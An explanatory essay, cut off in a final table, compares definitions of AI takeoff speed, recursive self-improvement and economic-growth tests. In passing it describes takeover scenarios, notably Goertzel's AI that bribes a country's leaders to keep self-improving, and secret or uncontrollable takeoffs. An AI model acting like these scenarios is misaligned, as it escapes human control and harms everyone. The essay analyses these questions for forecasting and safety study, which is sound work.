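# How AI takeoff speed is defined, and whether self-improvement over months counts as sharp

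## What is an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most definitions end the period at superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Its length matters because it limits how long governments, companies and researchers would have to notice the change and respond. Forecasters disagree a lot about that length, partly because they use terms differently.

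Suppose a forecaster expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in eight months. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing definitions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "moderate" for a takeoff that lasts months or years, so he would call this one moderate. But *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, gives "minutes, days, or months" as the range for a hard takeoff, which other writers call sharp. The same forecast can therefore be called moderate or sharp, depending on the definition.

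### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The worry about AI takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), but opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

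Good's argument leaves a step unstated. As Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the explosion depends on repetition: a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good's premises establish only the first of these steps, not how much each later one adds. If the first round added ten units of ability and every later round added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twenty units, so a system could improve itself repeatedly without an explosion.

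Good's argument also doesn't depend on how long each round of self-improvement takes. A round could take a day or five years, so two people can accept the argument and still disagree about takeoff speed.

### How much of the work must AI do?

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explains "recursive" by comparing it to listing someone's ancestors. You ask who their parents are, then ask the same question about the parents, and keep going. With AI, you ask a system to make a better child, then ask the child to do the same.

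This leaves open how much humans may help. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Eric Drexler, who expects future AI to consist of many specialised services, also rejects a yes-or-no test. Barnett describes Drexler's view as a continuum, from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

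An experiment from March 2026 falls somewhere in the middle. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic, had spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. After getting it down to just over two hours, he gave the job to an AI agent. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that the agent reached one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and one hour and 39 minutes five days later, with no intervention from Karpathy. The agent made unglamorous changes that he had missed, such as choosing better starting values for the training run.

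Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The agent improved the chatbot's training by itself, but the chatbot was far too weak to take over the agent's job and run the next round, so the loop never closed. Ord lists Karpathy's work among the minor examples of partial automation. Someone who reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a closed loop would say it hasn't started.

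AI companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Mint reported in September 2026 that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others require AI to do the job with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) takes the stricter view, using the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." Journalists have sometimes used the term more loosely. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement.

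OpenAI started with a much looser definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, describes RSI as the situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and the company said it already saw "early signs" of this. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) referred to "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI", which makes RSI a matter of degree. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", so he treats RSI as still to come.

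Much of the apparent gap between OpenAI's "early signs" and Anthropic's "not there yet" comes from the definitions. The companies' accounts of their work don't show that OpenAI is further along. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These are different measures, and both are self-reported. At both companies, people still choose the research directions and judge the results.

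Forecasts about RSI are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a probability of at least 60% by the end of 2028, but for something stricter. He told Axios he means a system that you could ask to make a better version of itself and that would then do so entirely on its own. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", although humans were still involved. He thought full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

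Full autonomy is probably a bad marker for the start of the acceleration, whatever its merits as a definition. The Hindustan Times article notes that closing the loop requires AI to do every task in the chain, including awkward ones such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Research could speed up considerably while people still handled the awkward tasks.

The terms "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" are easily confused with recursive self-improvement (RSI). An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress, which RSI could cause. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it, and it might not require RSI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, proposed RSI as the mechanism for a hard takeoff, but Barnett notes that he later suggested it wasn't necessary. Steadily larger training runs might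 be enough.

### Timelines, takeoff speed and impact

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when some milestone will arrive. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. "AGI in 2032" is a timeline in this sense. Takeoff speed concerns the time between two milestones, so a forecast of "superintelligence two years after AGI" is a claim about takeoff speed and could be right even if AGI came in 2060.

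Someone with a short timeline doesn't have to expect a fast takeoff, although the two often go together and people tend to assume they always do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives an example of a long timeline with a fast takeoff. In it, the only route to superintelligence is more computing power. Training a superintelligence takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, and training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. Both numbers are so large that both milestones may be a long way off. But the training run for superintelligence is only about 3.3 times the size of the other, so developers might get from one to the other in a year. Conversely, someone could expect AGI within five years and superintelligence only decades later.

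Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effects on a particular domain grow. Impact takeoff depends much more than capabilities takeoff on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. It can also differ between domains, because a hospital regulator or a shortage of factory equipment may hold AI back in one but not another.

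Either kind of takeoff can run ahead of the other. A company could develop vastly superhuman AI and use it internally for some time before economic statistics showed anything unusual. In the other direction, Anthropic considers a scenario in which capabilities stop improving and existing models go on spreading through the economy. It expects major changes even then, and points to its Mythos Preview model, which found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so that the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to patching them. (Anthropic doesn't think the stall is likely.)

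In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Sarma and colleagues report median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. The 69-year gap gives some idea of how far apart researchers expect ability and use to be. Some of it may come from wording, since different phrasings of the same question moved answers by ten to fifteen years. The answers are also old for this field, so the gap is more informative than either date. Still, a respondent who gave those two dates could expect both a very fast capability takeoff and slow change in working life.

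### Sharp, hard, fast, soft, slow and continuous

Writers have used each of these words in more than one sense, and the table gives two for each. The uses by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Tobias Baumann come from Barnett's catalogue. One of the entries for "continuous" comes from Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*.

| Word | One sense | Another sense |
|---|---|---|
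| Hard | A takeoff over minutes, days or months (LessWrong) | A single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control (Yudkowsky) |
| Soft | A takeoff over years or decades (LessWrong) | A gradual rise in autonomous AI's share of economic activity (Baumann) |
| Fast | A takeoff over minutes, hours or days (Bostrom) | An abrupt transition to very high economic growth (Christiano) |
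| Slow | A takeoff over decades or centuries (Bostrom) | A smoother transition to very high economic growth (Christiano) |
| Continuous | AI development stays roughly on the trend of past progress (Barnett) | A loose synonym for slow, soft or gradual (Issawiki) |
| Sharp | Discontinuous, with a sudden break from the earlier trend | Too quick for people to respond to while it happens |

"Slow" has probably caused the most confusion. The economist Robin Hanson got the label because he argued against Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, yet he also argued that AI could make the world economy double in months. "Continuous" can also mislead, because it sounds gentle. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerous to ski down.

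The LessWrong post about the word "slow" proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", where sharp means discontinuous. One commenter objects that a smooth takeoff may look very sharp to an ordinary person, who would have no time to keep track of events or exert control over them. A takeoff could easily be sharp to the people living through it without the curve being discontinuous.

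"Sharp left turn", a phrase from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, refers to the claim that an AI's capabilities might generalise to new domains when its alignment does not. It is not a measure of takeoff speed.

Another commenter under the same post complains that some people use "slow" to mean more than ten years and others use it to mean more than six months. The eight-month forecast is slow by the second standard, though it is moderate and sharp by others. The commenter usually names a starting point and an end point, then says how long getting from one to the other might take. This removes a lot of confusion, but it measures speed by elapsed time, while other writers measure it by the shape of growth or by how much capability AI gains per year.

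## How is takeoff speed defined by elapsed time?

The simplest way to define takeoff speed is to measure the time between a chosen starting point and end point. Almost everyone would agree that five minutes is fast and a hundred years is slow. People disagree about the durations in between, and they rarely choose the same two points.

### Bostrom's three categories

The best-known set of durations comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technology available in developed countries. He fixes this "human baseline" at its level in about 2014, so it doesn't rise if people become more capable. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of humanity.

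Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He distinguishes these categories because the time available affects what people could still do. During a slow takeoff, governments could try different approaches in turn, train new experts, and negotiate treaties with ways to enforce them. Bostrom thinks better solutions would appear along the way and make most earlier preparations obsolete. In a fast takeoff, people would have almost no time to deliberate and might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost. The outcome would depend entirely on preparations they had already made. At the slowest end of the fast range, someone might still manage a simple, pre-planned action, which Bostrom compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

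A moderate takeoff gives people some chance to respond with existing institutions and security systems, but Bostrom thinks they would not have time to develop new ones, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. A small group might also keep a moderate takeoff secret, for example inside a military research programme, whereas news of a slow one would have plenty of time to get out.

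The moderate category is wide enough to include both two months and nine years, although a government could do far more in nine years. In one of Bostrom's examples of a moderate takeoff, cheap digital workers flood labour markets over a period of years, while laid-off workers protest and press governments for a guaranteed income. That fits awkwardly with his claim that a moderate takeoff leaves no time to develop new systems, which is probably true of two months but false of nine years. His lists of durations also omit weeks, though he offers them as examples, not exact limits.

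Bostrom expected an explosive takeoff and thought a slow one unlikely. He admitted that nothing in history directly supports this, since the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries and the Agricultural Revolution took longer.

### Hard and semi-hard takeoffs

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his December 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, gives no duration. He argued that once an AI can improve the process that produces its own improvements, progress should either stall or accelerate rapidly. Progress at a pace that suits people would, in his view, require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He thought real progress would involve too many jumps and bottlenecks to calculate its path, so he predicted only "AI go FOOM".

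A commenter objected that without numbers, Yudkowsky couldn't accept a takeoff of an hour or a day while ruling out one of six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit Earth. In the same way, he thought he could call a human-paced takeoff unlikely without knowing the actual pace.

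Another commenter went after the mathematics. Yudkowsky had illustrated self-improvement with compound interest, where ability *y* grows in proportion to itself:

dy/dt = m × y

The commenter pointed out that *m* can take any value. Ability doubles about every two years if *m* is 0.35 per year, and about once a day if it is 250 per year. The equation has the same form in both cases and doesn't define a threshold between slow and fast growth. This criticism is fair, although Yudkowsky offered the equation only as an illustration.

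Nine days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument didn't depend on takeoff taking one week and would still hold if it took two years. He was thinking in computer steps. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Two years was the longest takeoff his argument allowed, and probably not what he expected. Elsewhere in the debate he described "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

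Hanson replied that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before. Their disagreement here was about warning time, which would be only a week if outsiders learned of a two-year takeoff in its last week.

In his 2014 blog post *Semihard Takeoff*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a category between hard and soft takeoff. He described a hard takeoff as one that takes five minutes or a similarly short time. He thought this was unlikely, and that someone would probably notice if the AI began ordering a lot of hardware or using the network strangely. In a semi-hard takeoff, an AI goes from slightly below human level to massively superhuman over a few years, with people and institutions involved throughout. In his example, an AI makes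 a fortune trading futures, buys off the leaders of Azerbaijan and continues improving itself there while the country stays at peace. Afifi-Sabet's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* quotes a similar estimate from Goertzel, that AI would become radically superhuman "within a few years" of reaching human level unless it holds back its own development.

Goertzel was less hopeful than Bostrom about what people could do with the time. He thought they could watch a semi-hard takeoff happen, but doubted that anything short of a worldwide dictatorship or a civilisation-wrecking war would stop it, because governments and companies would want to keep using the AI. He also thought that a much longer takeoff, with five years from toddler level to human level and five more to superhuman, would still be a "FOOM" on the timescale of human history.

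A takeoff of several months gets a different label in each of these schemes:

| Scheme | Starts at | Ends at | A takeoff of several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A representative human adult | Far above humanity's combined ability | Moderate |
| LessWrong | Often human level | Superintelligence able to control civilisation's fate | Hard |
| Yudkowsky | AI that can sustain its own improvement | Near the limits of its current hardware | Quick enough for his "FOOM" argument |
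| Goertzel | Slightly below human level | Massively superhuman | No label, but longer than hard and shorter than semi-hard |

Bostrom calls a takeoff of months "moderate," which sounds milder than his reasoning. Other writers call a takeoff of that length sharp for much the same reason, which is that people need time to respond.

### Davidson's 20%-to-100% measure

Tom Davidson proposed a more precise measure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of physical jobs, so a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts but the work with the wrench doesn't. The percentages refer to economic value and not to the number of tasks. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the weight of a task is its share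 of everything people earned in 2020:

weight of a task = total earned while doing that task ÷ total earned from all tasks

If people earned 2% of all pay while writing emails, writing emails would count for 2%.

"Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. To automate a task, AI must be able to do it, and there must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. A single system that could do half of all tasks, but only one at a time, would not count as 50% automation. The measure doesn't require any organisation to have adopted the AI. Davidson does not sort the results into categories, but he says a takeoff of a month would be fast and one of fifty years slow.

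His estimate relies on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He asks how much more of it developers would need to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and how quickly the amount in the largest training runs would grow. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he works through three cases:

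| Case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth each year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 0.5 years |
| Median | About 3,000 times | About 20 times | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | About 3 times | 16 years |

Because growth compounds, a hundredfold increase per year covers a tenfold gap in six months. The full model also simulates how rising investment and AI's own research speed up growth, and Open Philanthropy reports a median of three years for that model as well.

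Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson's personal probabilities are about 10% for a takeoff of under three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. He warned that these numbers were still changing and were not robust. They depend heavily on how much computing power AGI needs, for which his median estimate was 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. If his median were 10^31, his probability of a takeoff in under a year would rise from 25% to 40%.

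He put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year even if progress is continuous. The 100% system might not be much harder to build than the 20% system, and AI would probably be improving very quickly by the time the 20% system existed.

The three years end at AGI, by which Davidson means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year, unless people chose to go slower. His main reason was that a huge amount of AI labour would then be available for AI research.

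### Moving the start or the end

The same takeoff can be soft or hard depending on the starting point used to measure it. Suppose Davidson's central estimates are right, and AI can automate 20% of tasks in January 2030, all of them in January 2033, and reaches superintelligence nine months later. Takeoff lasts three years and nine months if measured from the 20% mark, which is soft by LessWrong's durations, but only nine months if measured from AGI, which is hard.

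Both counts give a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's durations, but only because his moderate category is so wide. If the final stage took five days, his label would also depend on the starting point. The takeoff would be fast if counted from AGI and moderate if counted from the 20% mark.

Davidson's three years and Bostrom's categories cover different periods. Bostrom's takeoff starts when AI reaches the level of a representative adult, and Davidson's three years end when AI can do the work of every kind of professional, so most of those three years may be over before Bostrom's takeoff starts. A better comparison with Bostrom would use another end point that Davidson considers, the date when there is enough computing power to run ten billion AGIs. He suggests it as a sign that AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. In his model, this date usually comes less than two years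 after developers first train AGI.

Changing the start and end points also changes Davidson's probabilities. If he measures the time from when AI could automate 20% of the tasks in AI research to when it could automate 100%, rather than using tasks in the whole economy, his probability of a takeoff in under one year falls from 25% to 10%, and in under three years from 50% to 30%. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than most other work. By the time AI could automate 20% of the whole economy, it would already be speeding up its own development, so the economy-wide measure leaves out some of the slower early progress.

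Takeoff takes longer still when it is measured by actual use of AI. If AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, Davidson expects organisations to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. He expects ordinary delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers, and caution about handing over decisions.

Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has started building a ring around the sun by February 1. A month is too long for Bostrom's fast category, but Bostrom starts counting only at human level. If the AI reached that level on January 28, he could call the same event a fast takeoff of four days. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point about Yudkowsky's scenario, which could last anywhere from a few hours to a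 few years "depending on what point you measured from".

The start could be much earlier than any of these. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* asked why anyone wouldn't have started the clock already, since people had been using AI for over fifty years and machines beat humans in many domains.

### Can anyone date the milestones?

Elapsed time needs no unit of capability, which is a big advantage. Bostrom also wrote a formula for the rate at which a system's intelligence increases, but conceded that it was only qualitative until someone specified how to quantify intelligence. To count the months between two milestones, observers only have to agree on when AI reached each one.

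There may be no single day on which a system first matches a representative adult, because it might beat most adults at mathematics and still fail at something most adults find easy. Davidson's 20% mark is more exact but harder to observe. Whether AI could "readily" do a task depends on what would happen if organisations spent up to a year adapting to it, and they might never try. Davidson admits that his capability measures are mostly not straightforward to measure, and that they risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

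Davidson used AI's revenue to estimate where it stood on the scale. He calculated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, because roughly half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to pay for labour. AI was bringing in less than $100 billion a year when he wrote, so he concluded that it probably couldn't readily automate even 1%. But this infers what AI could do from what people were already paying for. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities. If so, observers who rely on revenue could date the start of the takeoff years too late.

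They could also date it too early. Davidson notes that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of it. AI could pass the 20% mark similarly, through many narrow tools introduced over decades. His measure would then give a very long takeoff even if going from narrow tools to AGI took only months.

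Davidson also counts the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth had recently been about 3%, so he treats 5% as a sign that "crazy stuff is happening", and at 20% he expects people to be struggling to keep up. These thresholds are easier to date, because statisticians could identify the year growth reached each one. But growth measures AI's impact, which may lag far behind its abilities.

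Some of the pairs of milestones that matter most for policy are the hardest to forecast. Davidson mentions the time between AI that convinces more than 30% of world leaders that the technology will be transformative and AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. His model offers no straightforward way to calculate this. Later forecasters such as the AI Futures Project also measure the time between named milestones, so their results also depend on which milestones they choose. Agreeing on the milestones would resolve only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people who share definitions, training and data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

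In his slides, Davidson responds to the objection that 20% is an arbitrary starting point by instead giving the pace of growth at fixed times before full automation, which requires no starting point. In his median case, world output takes 21 years to double when full automation is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five years away and 0.7 years when it is one year away. Someone still has to choose the end point, but these figures show how the pace changes during a takeoff, which a single duration does not. Two takeoffs can both last three years even if AI improves steadily in one and barely changes until the final month in the other.

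## What does "slow" mean when takeoff is defined by the shape of growth?

Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* defines a slow takeoff by whether world output doubles slowly before it doubles quickly, and sets no minimum length for the takeoff. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano added that the same pattern should hold at other scales, for example with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. If output doubles in one year without a complete four-year doubling first, the takeoff is fast.

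The word "complete" matters. An economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over any four years that include that year, so the rule would be trivial if the intervals could overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who tested the rule against economic history for the research group AI Impacts, requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins. If Y(t) is world output at time t, and the first one-year doubling begins at time s, then takeoff is slow if there is some time t for which

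t + 4 ≤ s and Y(t + 4) ≥ 2 × Y(t)

Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows by 100%. At 3% a year, which is close to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So takeoff is slow under Christiano's rule if the world spends a few years at roughly six times its usual growth rate before growth reaches 100%.

### A slow takeoff with an eightfold rise in 3.5 years

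Suppose successive doublings of world output take 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 years:

| Length of doubling | Begins in year | Ends in year | Average growth per year | Output at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 0 | 16 | 4% | 2 |
| 8 years | 16 | 24 | 9% | 4 |
| 4 years | 24 | 28 | 19% | 8 |
| 2 years | 28 | 30 | 41% | 16 |
| 1 year | 30 | 31 | 100% | 32 |
| 0.5 years | 31 | 31.5 | 300% | 64 |

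This takeoff is slow because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. It is also slow under the version of the definition that compares an eight-year doubling with a two-year one. But output grows eightfold over the last three doublings, which take only 3.5 years in total. At 3% annual growth, the same increase would take about 70 years.

Now suppose the doublings take 16, 8, 5 and 1 years, with steady growth during each one. Output rises by only about 74% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast. Yet it gives people more time than the slow one, because the eightfold rise that ends with the first one-year doubling takes 14 years instead of seven.

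Slow and fast takeoff differ in how suddenly growth speeds up. If each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, the takeoff is still slow, but if each takes a fifth as long, it may be fast. Growth after the four-year doubling also matters little. If output doubled in 16, 8, 4 and 4 years, and then in a week, the takeoff would still be slow.

Kokotajlo looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many years. He found two likely cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Another such doubling probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution isn't on his list, so it was slow by this standard.

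### Christiano's reasons and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano's basic argument is that people will probably build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power almost as much. He therefore expects growth to pass through intermediate rates. In the fast takeoff he rejects, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

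"Slow" in this sense is mostly a claim about the world before AGI. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* describes the slow takeoff hypothesis as predicting that AGI will emerge when weaker AI is already "a really big deal". By then, many alignment problems would have appeared in systems too weak to threaten human survival.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's post passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mostly accepted the first premise, since one can nearly always find a slightly worse predecessor in hindsight, but he objected to the second. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but an almost-critical pile produces little power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. He also asked where he could find the earlier company with 95% of Jeff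 Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about chimpanzees for the same reason. Chimps have most of the brain machinery that humans do, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano thought this was a poor guide to AI because evolution didn't select chimps for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still got from something like a chimp to a human without adding many genes, so some small changes in design must bring a huge range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

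Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's second premise can fail, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky said he was only describing possibilities the evidence hadn't ruled out. Christiano's view rests on what usually happens when people work hard to improve a technology, so the history of other technologies is directly relevant to it.

### When output lags behind ability

Yudkowsky didn't expect growth of 3,000% either. In his main scenario, the economy grows at 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He was happy to predict that output wouldn't double over four years before it doubled over one, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. In that scenario, nobody would live through a period of fast growth, so people watching output for a warning wouldn't get one.

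Christiano's rule is also hard to apply to a less extreme case. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it between March and September, and the company uses it only internally. World output grows by 3% that year. Output hasn't doubled within four years or within one year, so the rule doesn't yet classify the takeoff. It might do so years later, if output eventually doubles within a year, but that would be too late for a government deciding what to do in June.

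Economic output can lag behind AI capability for ordinary reasons. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. People can already design one in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time if approval still took months. A commenter under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* doubts that the world economy would reach even 25% annual growth before AI became very superhuman, if AI arrived soon and improved mainly through software.

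*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress can produce a fast takeoff even if AI enters the economy without delay, because AI's share of output may be too small to notice until AI is close to transforming everything. A reply, apparently from Christiano, works through a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output.

If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100, because the total then grows from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1, so the total was about 101. With some ordinary growth in human output, the total doubles over those four years, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

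If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 12.5 and the total is 112.5. The total has risen by about an eighth over the previous four years, so this takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout and never jumped.

The model leaves out the possibility that people and AI produce more together than they would separately, which would raise output earlier and make a slow takeoff more likely. The reply gives perhaps a 30% chance that this effect is enough to guarantee a slow takeoff simply because AI can handle short tasks before long ones. Another commenter thinks the effect is small enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole. According to the reply, the same takeoff could also count as slow or fast depending on how AI research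 is valued relative to other intellectual work.

The respondent raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, while his probability for the most abrupt scenarios fell below 10%. The word "fast" doesn't distinguish between these beliefs. He had come to expect growth close to the boundary of the rule, but found a sudden leap less likely than before.

### How to measure a jump

A takeoff is continuous if AI roughly follows the path that earlier progress would have led people to expect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above that path. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

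The calculation is simple. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses this method:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything larger as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value stands out from it.

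The slow takeoff in the table would be only a small discontinuity. Suppose someone measures output in year 28, expects it to keep doubling every four years, and measures again in year 31.5. Output has doubled three times, which is 12 years of expected progress in 3.5 years. The discontinuity is 8.5 years, too small to count as even moderate. If the observer had noticed that each doubling took half as long as the one before and projected that trend, there would be no discontinuity.

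The path in the table is a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity at a definite date (here, year 32) if nothing stopped it. World output over the last 10,000 years also roughly fits a hyperbola. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of growth "continuous, but fast". Such growth follows a single trend, although the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

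*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) shows how much the size of a discontinuity depends on the expected curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, it was a discontinuity of around 400 years. But the growth of those ships was closer to hyperbolic, and compared with a hyperbolic trend, the discontinuity is only 11 or 13 years.

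The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but it was no improvement for messages of more than about 1,400 words, because it was so slow that a ship would have delivered them sooner.

AI Impacts' researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest, equal to around 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. The researchers picked trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so technology in general probably has fewer. They found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. On the whole, this favours Christiano's view that progress is usually continuous, but it's weak evidence about a technology that could help improve itself.

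One of the ten events also shows how Yudkowsky could be right. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it without stopping. The plane that did so in 1919 was about four times faster than the best passenger ships. AI abilities might likewise improve smoothly until they pass some threshold and their effects suddenly increase.

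AI Impacts notes that if AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, each step might be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity. But if the growth rate rose quickly enough, people would experience something much like one. AI Impacts thinks this scenario needs a special argument, because positive feedback loops are common and few of them come to dominate the world.

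### Barnett's list and Hanson's question

Christiano's rule and continuity are two of the entries in Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue. The definitions disagree partly because they ask about different things:

| Definition | What someone would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, or "foom" (Yudkowsky) | Does one system quickly become too capable for the rest of the world to control? |
| Hanson's alternative | Do many projects advance together, with none far ahead of the rest? |
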